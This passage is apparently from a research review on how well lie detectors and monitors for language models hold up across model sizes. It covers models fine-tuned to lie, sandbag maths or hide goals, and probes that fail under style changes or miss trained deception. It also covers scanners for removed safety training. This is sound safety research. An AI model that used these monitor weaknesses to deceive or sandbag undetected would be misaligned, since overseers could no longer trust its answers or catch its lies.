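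They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, where 0.5 is chance. All four scores rose with the models' general capability, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. Even a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation in ranks unexplained, and the trend can differ between detectors within one family. These are the scores for Gemma 4, from the least to the most capable model:

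| Detector | E2B | E4B | 26B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Apollo probe | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

If larger Gemma 4 models simply represented lying more clearly, both probes should improve with model size. The Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy could also have fallen because of where the experimenter set the threshold, which doesn't affect AUROC.

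The judge's score rises with model capability partly because more capable models give it more text to read, which has nothing to do with hidden beliefs. Its three lowest scores, 0.53 to 0.60, are for Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma 3 models, which are among the least capable in the comparison and don't write out their reasoning before answering. The other 28 models scored between 0.74 and 0.99.

### Models trained to lie

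A model prompted to lie is a poor stand-in for one that has learned to deceive. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models, all based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B, to hide something, which the models deny when asked directly. One type invents academic citations on AI safety questions, another holds a secret belief about the user's gender, and a third deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions in English.

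A fine-tuned model might deny something by reflex, or sincerely believe the denial. To establish that these models believed otherwise, the researchers trained them to reason in writing about the hidden behaviour, and discarded every response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. This trained reasoning might not reflect what the models actually compute, so the researchers also looked for the belief on new tasks, such as translating a first-person sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.5 models acted on the secret gender in 60% of these tests, and the Qwen 3.6 models in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

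Cooney and colleagues admit that this check is biased. It keeps only lies that a reader of the model's reasoning can recognise, which favours the chain-of-thought judge. The check is also circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. The test excludes lies that leave no readable trace, so even the probes may look better than they would against a model that reveals less.

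The probes and the log-probability classifier still did much worse than on prompted lies:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached 0.82, helped by the bias in the check.

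The two probes have the same AUROC on trained models, so they rank lies equally well, but the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 can reach a balanced accuracy of 0.68 at the best threshold. The researchers set the thresholds on ordinary chat responses, and the Apollo probe's threshold evidently worked poorly on questions about hidden behaviour.

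The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier fail on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning, so training was not the only cause of the drop. Both were again near chance when the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B model a system prompt describing the secret about gender. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning is the more likely reason for its decline.

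Broader training data recovers much of the loss. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts covering 28 kinds of material, and tested them on seven of Cooney and colleagues' trained models and one new one. One probe had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 on the maths model. This suggests that the earlier probes missed lies that were detectable from the activations. However, the study also kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged, and asking the model directly did about as well as the probe (median AUROC 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe).

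All of these models have 27 billion parameters, so these results don't show how the detection of trained lies changes with model size. The rising trend that Cooney and colleagues found applies only to prompted lies.

### The same probes under changes of style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested deception probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On the original test data, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size, too close to the maximum of 1 to show a trend with model size. The researchers then rewrote the material in eight styles, including pirate speech, Shakespearean English and sarcasm. According to Papernotes' online summary of the paper, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

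| Probe's training data | Test data | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral style | Eight new styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Neutral plus four styles | Four other styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The second row shows that both models contained the information needed to detect deception. The paper concludes that the apparent decline in the first row came from the narrow training data rather than from model size. I think this is right, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The best layer was 33 of 34 in the smaller model and 27 of 62 in the larger one. If the style tests used these layers, the first row compares a probe near the end of one network with a probe near the middle of the other.

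The probes with near-perfect scores were probably detecting the instruction to lie rather than actual lies. Papernotes reports that in 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model may not have deceived, because it sometimes answered correctly despite the instruction. By the formula $1 - u/2$, where $u$ is the fraction of such cases, a probe that detected only actual lies would score between about 0.80 and 0.86, but these probes scored 0.998 or more.

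### Concealed knowledge in larger models

Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, found a clearer decline with size, but their detector uses a model's text, not its activations. They prompted or fine-tuned models to hide what they knew about a topic such as athletes or wars. They then had these models and ordinary ones write short stories on unrelated subjects, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups' stories apart.

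The classifier detected fine-tuned concealment at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but prompted concealment became harder to detect as the models grew. On Llama 3 70B and three GPT models, the classifier gave every story the same label, even though it was trained on stories from the model being tested, and a larger classifier did no better.

Cooney and colleagues found the opposite, with trained lies harder to detect than prompted ones. The kind of training probably explains much of the difference. Ashok and colleagues' fine-tuned models wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more, so the classifier could detect the damage. Cooney and colleagues trained on lightly edited transcripts of the model's own behaviour, mixed with ordinary trivia questions, partly to limit such damage.

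A model can also conceal something without writing anything false, as when it writes a story about a dragon and avoids mentioning athletes. A more capable model may simply be better at applying the instruction only where it is relevant, so its stories show less trace of it. Its activations could still encode the instruction, but the study did not test probes.

| Study | What the detector reads | Deception tested | Trend with size or capability |
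|---|---|---|---|
| Cooney and colleagues | Activations, log-probabilities or written reasoning | Prompted lies | Rises |
| *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* | Activations | Prompted lies, original style | At the ceiling throughout |
| *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* | Activations | Prompted lies, new styles | Falls with narrow training data, flat with varied data |
| Ashok and colleagues | Output text | Prompted concealment | Falls |
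| Ashok and colleagues | Output text | Fine-tuned concealment | Easy to detect throughout |

These results are compatible. Prompted lies seem easier to read from the activations of larger models, as long as the test resembles the probe's training data, but larger models also seem to leave fewer traces of concealment in unrelated text. In all three studies, a detector's success depended heavily on how the experimenter produced the deception.

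### Comparing at a fixed false-alarm rate

A monitor either raises an alarm or doesn't, so its usefulness depends on one part of the ROC curve, while AUROC averages over the whole curve. Researchers can instead compare models at a fixed false-alarm rate. They set each model's threshold so that, for example, 1% of honest answers exceed it, then measure the share of lies that exceed it. They can also fix the share of lies caught and compare false-alarm rates. Each model needs its own threshold because probe scores have no common scale across models.

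If scores follow normal curves of equal spread, the detection rate at 1% false alarms is as follows:

| AUROC | Lies caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% |
| 0.90 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.98 | 72% |
| 0.99 | 83% |

Real scores can be much worse than this. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. At 2% it caught 56.8%.

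The trend with size can also depend on the rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave Qwen 3.5 agents a hidden side task and measured how many of the relevant steps a probe flagged:

| False-alarm rate | 2B | 9B | 27B | 122B | 397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 41% | 73% | 75% | 50% |
| 5% | 28% | 68% | 89% | 91% | 86% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, detection seems to drop sharply in the largest model, while at 5% it barely changes. A different type of probe caught 75% at 27 billion parameters and 73% at 397 billion, also with 1% false alarms, so the sharp drop is due more to the probe than to the model.

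Setting such a threshold accurately requires many honest examples. With 500 honest answers, only about five score above a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, so the true rate could easily be half or twice that. With 10,000, the typical error is about a tenth of the rate. The threshold also has to be based on scores for whole responses. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code for the Apollo probe had set its threshold on individual tokens. After they corrected this, the detection rate on role-play lies fell from 96% to 73.2%.

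Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used fixed detection rates in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a study at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. They trained Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters on human-style preferences. A probe sent suspicious responses to a careful reviewer and the rest to a simulated cheap reviewer who usually preferred a lie. With the probe set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception after training fell from 34% of responses in the smallest model to 14% in the largest.

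This figure is closer to a measure of safety than AUROC is, because it combines how often a model deceives with how often the probe misses the deception. Its decline therefore can't be credited to the probe alone. Larger models already deceived less before the reinforcement learning stage, and in most of the experiments that difference mattered about as much as the quality of the reward signal. The decline was robust only when the probe detected at least 80% of lies.

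### Transfer to new kinds of deception

Testing a probe on a kind of deception it was not trained on helps show whether it detects a general representation of lying or only a correlate. Scores usually fall in these tests. Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to say whether they had lied. The AUROC was 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie and about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones.

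At a fixed detection rate, poor transfer shows up as false alarms. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues report the share of honest responses that their probes flagged while catching 90% of lies:

| Probe's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Other datasets | 3.7% to 14% | 43% to 67% |

The transferred probes missed about as little deception as before, but they flagged up to two thirds of Qwen's honest responses, which reviewers in a real system would have to read. A researcher who looked only at the rate of missed deception would not see this problem.

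A stricter test compares lies with honest statements that use the same words. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models deny having the same hidden goal, which only one of them had, and a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Vocabulary can't explain this result, although differences between the two fine-tuned models might. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) also compared lies with identically worded honest replies, using a direction meant to capture the model's knowledge. On Mistral, the AUROC was 0.840, well above the study's null baseline of 0.755. On Qwen it was 0.602 against 0.584, and on Gemma the direction did not separate lies from honest replies. A method that works in one model family may fail in another.

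Researchers can compare transfer across model sizes by leaving out one kind of deception at a time, training on the others, and plotting the error on familiar and unfamiliar kinds against model size. If both errors fall together, the larger models probably represent deception more clearly. If only the error on familiar kinds falls, the probe is more likely to be using features of those datasets. A failure to transfer doesn't mean that the larger model lacks a general representation, as the recovery with varied styles in Gemma 3 shows. Researchers should also keep the threshold unchanged for the unfamiliar kind, because a monitor in use would have no labelled examples of a new kind of lie with which to reset it.

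## Testing a metric on models whose differences are known

Researchers can test whether a metric keeps its meaning across model sizes by building models that differ in known ways. The simplest test uses two models that differ only in width.

### Widening a network without changing it

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, widened networks by copying units and dividing each unit's outgoing weights by its number of copies. They wanted to speed up the training of large networks, but the method also works as a test on paper. In a transformer, it takes three steps:

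1. Everything that writes to the residual stream, including the token embedding, writes each coordinate $r$ times. The activation $h$ becomes $h' = (h, h, \dots, h)$.
2. Everything that reads from the stream gets $r$ copies of its weights, each divided by $r$. A reading $Wh$ becomes $r \cdot (W/r)\,h = Wh$.
3. The normalisation steps copy their learned factors. The norm and the square root of the width both grow by $\sqrt{r}$, so the normalised activation is $r$ copies of the old one.

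The widened model gives the same output on every prompt. With $r = 8$, our small invented model matches the large one's width and activation norm.

A model that uses one matrix for both input and output embeddings needs two after widening, because only the output side is divided by $r$. Widths that are not whole multiples of the original also need care. *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (2023) notes that layer normalisation left small discrepancies in some earlier methods, and *LEMON* (2023) rescales the learned factors to avoid them.

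### What widening does to each measure

**Steering.** The direction $d$ becomes $d' = (d, \dots, d)/\sqrt{r}$, which still has length 1. Adding a vector of length $m$ along $d'$ adds only $m/\sqrt{r}$ along $d$ in each copy, so at small doses the effect falls by $\sqrt{r}$. At a relative dose of $c$, the added vector is

$$c\,\lVert h'\rVert\, d' = c\,\sqrt{r}\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{(d,\dots,d)}{\sqrt{r}} = c\,\lVert h\rVert\,(d,\dots,d)$$

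This is the original intervention copied $r$ times, so the dose-response curve stays the same. A random vector mostly creates differences between copies, which cancel in the next layer, so its effect at a fixed relative dose falls by a factor of $\sqrt{r}$.

If the experimenter copies the MLP neurons too, each copy makes $1/r$ of the original neuron's contribution, so ablating one copy has about $1/r$ of the original effect. Ablating all the copies, or deleting the whole direction $d'$, has the full original effect.

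**Effective rank.** Every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix grows by a factor of $r$, and the additional eigenvalues are zero. This leaves the shares of variance, and therefore the three effective ranks, unchanged.

**Probes.** A probe on the wide model can make exactly the same predictions as one on the original model, because its weights for the $r$ copies add up. However, it can replace a weight vector $w$ with weights of $w/r$ on each copy, which reduces the squared length from $\lVert w\rVert^2$ to $\lVert w\rVert^2/r$. A fixed penalty on squared weights is therefore $r$ times weaker. Dividing all activations by their typical norm fixes this, but standardising each coordinate does not.

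| Measure | Change after widening | With $r = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Steering effect, fixed vector length | Falls by $\sqrt{r}$ | 35% of the original |
| Steering effect, fixed relative dose | None | 100% |
| Concept effect divided by random effect | Rises by $\sqrt{r}$ | 283% |
| Effect of ablating one neuron | Falls by about $r$ | 12.5% |
| Effect of ablating a whole direction | None | 100% |
| Participation ratio | None | 100% |
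| Participation ratio divided by width | Falls by $r$ | 12.5% |
| Accuracy of a probe with no weight penalty | None | 100% |
| Strength of a fixed weight penalty | Falls by $r$ | 12.5% |

The test is also a good way to find programming errors. Researchers can widen a real model with $r = 2$, run their measurement code on both versions, and check that the results differ only as predicted, apart from rounding.

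A similar test works for depth. A layer whose output weights are all zero adds nothing to the residual stream, so inserting one doesn't change what the network computes. If the experimenter inserts one after each of the small model's 24 layers, every computation keeps its relative depth. But if all 24 go at the end, the activation that was halfway through the network is now a quarter of the way through. A score read at 50% depth can then change even though the computation hasn't, while matching layers by their neighbours would still find the right layer.

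### Why passing is not enough

If a score differs between two networks that compute the same function, it is not scale-invariant. But equal scores prove little, since a metric that always returns 1 also gives equal scores.

Copying also adds no new directions, so the test can't reveal problems that new directions cause. The widened model has 8,192 coordinates, but its activations still vary along at most 1,024 directions, so a probe can't fit random labels any better than before. Training accuracy therefore passes the test, although it is badly inflated in a real model of that width. Raw CKA also passes, even though its chance baseline rises with width when the coordinates are independent.

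Trained networks do not use extra width only to store copies. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens recommend adding a little noise to the copied weights before further training so that the copies can learn different things, unless the training method is already random enough. A metric therefore also needs a test on networks that learned to use their width.

### Planting a property of known strength

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, planted effects of known size in an artificial language and measured them in networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 256 units. The language had 60 word forms, each used in four classes, much as "walk" can be a noun or a verb. One effect, the interaction, was specific to each combination of form and class. They varied its strength and gave it a rank between 4 and 177. Their metric is each effect's share of the structure in the hidden layer.

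They first tested the metric without training, by writing the effects directly into vectors. At widths of 768 or more, a planted interaction share of 0.10 gave a median reading of 0.101, and a share of 0.50 gave 0.503. When they planted no interaction, the metric still detected one in about 5% of cases, which is the intended rate.

A second metric, the overlap between the directions of two effects, depended much more on width. For unrelated effects, it fell from 0.175 at width 8 to 0.001 at width 2,048, close to what chance predicts. When the researchers planted a real overlap, the metric detected it in 9% of runs at width 8 and 89% at width 2,048. An overlap found only in large models could therefore also have been present in small ones and gone undetected.

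They then trained networks on the language, in 37,800 runs. With the planted strength held constant, the interaction's measured share rose with width in networks with the ReLU activation function. The odds of the share (the share divided by the rest) grew by about 37% with each doubling of width. Rank alone made almost no difference. The narrowest networks also predicted the language much worse, so they had probably learned less of the interaction. The direct test supports this explanation over a fault in the metric, but the recovery figures published for that test are for wider vectors than any of the trained networks had.

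The null case also changed after training. When the language contained no interaction, the metric detected one in 45% of the ReLU networks. The interaction was tiny, with a median share of 0.006 at the widest layer, but it seems to be real, because a nonlinear network can create interactions that its training data lack. A model may therefore score above zero for a property that was absent from its training data.

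A similar test for an honesty metric could begin with real activations from every model in a size series. The experimenter labels ordinary prompts at random and adds a vector to the activations of one group, so that the gap between the groups is known. The gap should be in units that suit the metric, such as standard deviations along the chosen direction for a probe. Several strengths are necessary, as these invented readings show:

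| Planted strength | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

At a strength of 0.2 the models' scores are nearly equal, even though the large model's zero is too high and its unit is half the size. A test at that strength alone would have missed both problems.

The next step would be to fine-tune models of every size to conceal the same fact, check that they conceal it equally often, and compare the metric's readings. If the readings differ, the cause could be the metric or the way each model learned to conceal the fact. The test with planted vectors helps to distinguish these causes.

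### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare questionnaire scores between groups, such as people in two countries. They model the answer to each question as an intercept plus a loading times the trait, which is the same form as $s = a + bq$. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same trait in the same way in every group. There are three levels:

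| Level | What is equal between groups | Equivalent for models | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Number of traits, and which questions measure each | Same structure | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Same unit | Correlations and slopes |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Same zero | Averages |

Researchers fit a statistical model in which the loadings and intercepts can differ between groups. They then require the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts. If either step makes the fit clearly worse, that level of invariance fails. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that when even the configural level fails, the groups' scores cannot be compared at all.

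Researchers can apply this to neural networks by treating each network as a group, the prompts as respondents, and several readings of one property as the questions. The readings could come from four honesty probes, each trained on a different kind of lie, including sycophancy. If all four probes rank prompts alike in the small model, but the sycophancy probe disagrees with the others in the large one, the structure has changed, and a single honesty score would hide the change.

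When only some questions fail, researchers can let those questions differ between groups and use the stable ones as anchors. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) uses anchors to put groups on a common scale. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies the idea to language models taking the same benchmark in several languages, using as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages.

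Invariance tests can't detect a change of unit that all the probes share. Suppose three honesty probes have loadings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 in the small model. If the loadings are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 in the large model, the test shows that the third probe has changed. If they are 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2, the test can't distinguish a doubling of every probe's unit from honesty itself varying twice as much between prompts. Anchors that all drift together cause the same problem, so invariance tests can't replace tests on models with planted differences.

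### Is the metric just measuring capability?

A metric can have a stable zero and unit and still measure general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) introduced a check for this in safety benchmarks. They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and found the weighted combination that varied most across models. This combination explained 71% of the variance, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then computed the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark.

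The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and −0.67 for a sycophancy test, on which more capable models did worse. The correlation also depended on the formula used to measure a property. On the same questions, two scores for calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had very different correlations with accuracy, 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for the root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score combines calibration with how well the model separates right from wrong answers, so it mostly tracks accuracy across different models.

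Later work adds a comparison with other measures of the same property. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks for the same concept agree more with one another than with benchmarks for other concepts. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more with one another than benchmarks for the same concept did. An honesty probe should likewise agree more with a steering measure of honesty than with a probe for grammar.

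Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, removed the part of each ranking that a knowledge score could predict, then correlated what remained. Scores on two tests of harmful compliance still had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, so knowledge does not explain why the tests agree. Correlations from small samples were unreliable. The correlation between two safety scores was −0.64 in seven models but +0.02 in 18, and a quarter of random seven-model subsets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even with about 20 models, they could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.62.

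Adjusting for capability is risky within a size series. Kearns (2026) found in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for model size. If capability rises with every step in size, adjusting for it also removes the trend the researcher wants to measure.

A better check is to vary capability and honesty separately at each model size. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on mathematics and another to lie about facts it knows. A good honesty metric should change clearly for the second copy but barely for the first, provided the mathematics training doesn't affect the first copy's honesty.

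### A trial of fixed thresholds

The Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS) tests whether someone has removed a model's safety training, using thresholds that have to work for many models. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) used 16 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and measured, in standard deviations, the distance between the two groups' average activations. AMS passes a model if the distance is above 3.5, gives a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and reports missing safety training below 2.0.

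Messenger tested 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. It classified each model using thresholds recalculated from the other 13, and 10 of the 14 received the expected label. Half of the models were ordinary chat models, so a test that passed every model would have been right for 7 of the 14. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 42% to 92%.

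| Misclassified model | Separation | Expected | Predicted | Harmful requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, chat-tuned | 1.39 | Pass | Missing | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal direction removed | 3.33 | Warning | Missing | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B, refusal direction removed | 4.54 | Warning | Pass | 100% |
| DarkIdol, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 | Missing | Pass | 97% |

The first two predictions fit the models' behaviour better than the expected labels did, but the last two are badly wrong. The original Gemma 2 9B had a separation of 4.66 and obeyed only 5% of the harmful requests, so models with almost the same separation behaved in opposite ways.

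AMS also compares a model's direction with that of a trusted original. Messenger reports that this check detects the modified Gemma model. However, the similarity at the selected layer was 0.83, above the stated limit of 0.8, so the detection depends on other layers. DarkIdol passes this check too.

The readings were imprecise. When Messenger resampled the 16 pairs, the typical 95% interval was 3.4 standard deviations wide, and 62% of the intervals included the pass threshold. The readings for the three Llama 3 chat models, from smallest to largest, were 4.55, 8.37 and 5.67, with overlapping intervals, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the threshold drifts with size.

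There is a reason to expect some drift. AMS computes the direction and the separation from the same prompts, so chance differences count as separation. For two unrelated groups of $n$ prompts, the expected reading is about

$$\sqrt{2D/n}$$

where $D$ is the participation ratio of the activations. With 16 prompts per group, this is 1.6 when $D$ is 20 and 3.5, the pass threshold, when $D$ is 100. Matched pairs reduce the problem, and the two base models in the trial read only 0.5 and 0.7, so it was probably small there. Computing the direction from half of the pairs and the separation from the other half would remove it.

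Other methods try to make readings comparable before setting a threshold. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) standardises each score against trusted reference models. Its method wrongly flagged 11% of harmless modifications in model families that were not used to set the threshold. *N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rescales activations by how much they vary on harmless text, then measures the angles at which successive activations move away from the harmless range. Its score ranks more than 40 models in largely the same order as adversarial safety testing does. It also separates safety-trained and altered versions of one 4-billion-parameter model, which is a useful test because size is constant. Widening a network by copying does not change these angles, but random angles cluster more tightly around 90 degrees as the number of independent directions grows, so the score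 needs a separate chance baseline at every size.

### How many models are enough?

Resampling concepts or prompts does not capture differences between training runs, so establishing a trend also requires repeated runs with new seeds. Houghton and colleagues found that two runs on the same language differed by 0.70 in one effect's share at width 8, but by 0.16 at width 32. Small models may therefore need more seeds than large ones, but they also take less compute to train.

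Suppose that a probe's AUROC varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.03 at every size. The researcher fits a straight line to models evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The 95% margin of error for the total change across this range is:

| Number of sizes | One run per size | Three runs per size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.54 | ±0.06 |
| 4 | ±0.17 | ±0.05 |
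| 5 | ±0.12 | ±0.05 |
| 6 | ±0.10 | ±0.04 |
| 8 | ±0.08 | ±0.04 |

One run at each of three model sizes is almost useless, because a line fitted to three points leaves very little information about the noise. Doing three runs at each size improves the estimate more than going from three sizes to eight. But three sizes are too few to reliably distinguish a steady trend from a jump or a curve, so five sizes with three runs each would be a reasonable minimum.

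With three runs per size, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a trend if the true change is about 40% larger than the margin, or roughly 0.07 with five sizes. Excluding a trend requires deciding beforehand what change would matter, such as 0.05, and checking that the whole interval lies between −0.05 and +0.05. With five sizes and three runs each, the interval fits within that range only if the estimated change is almost exactly zero. With one run per size, even eight sizes are too few for it to fit.
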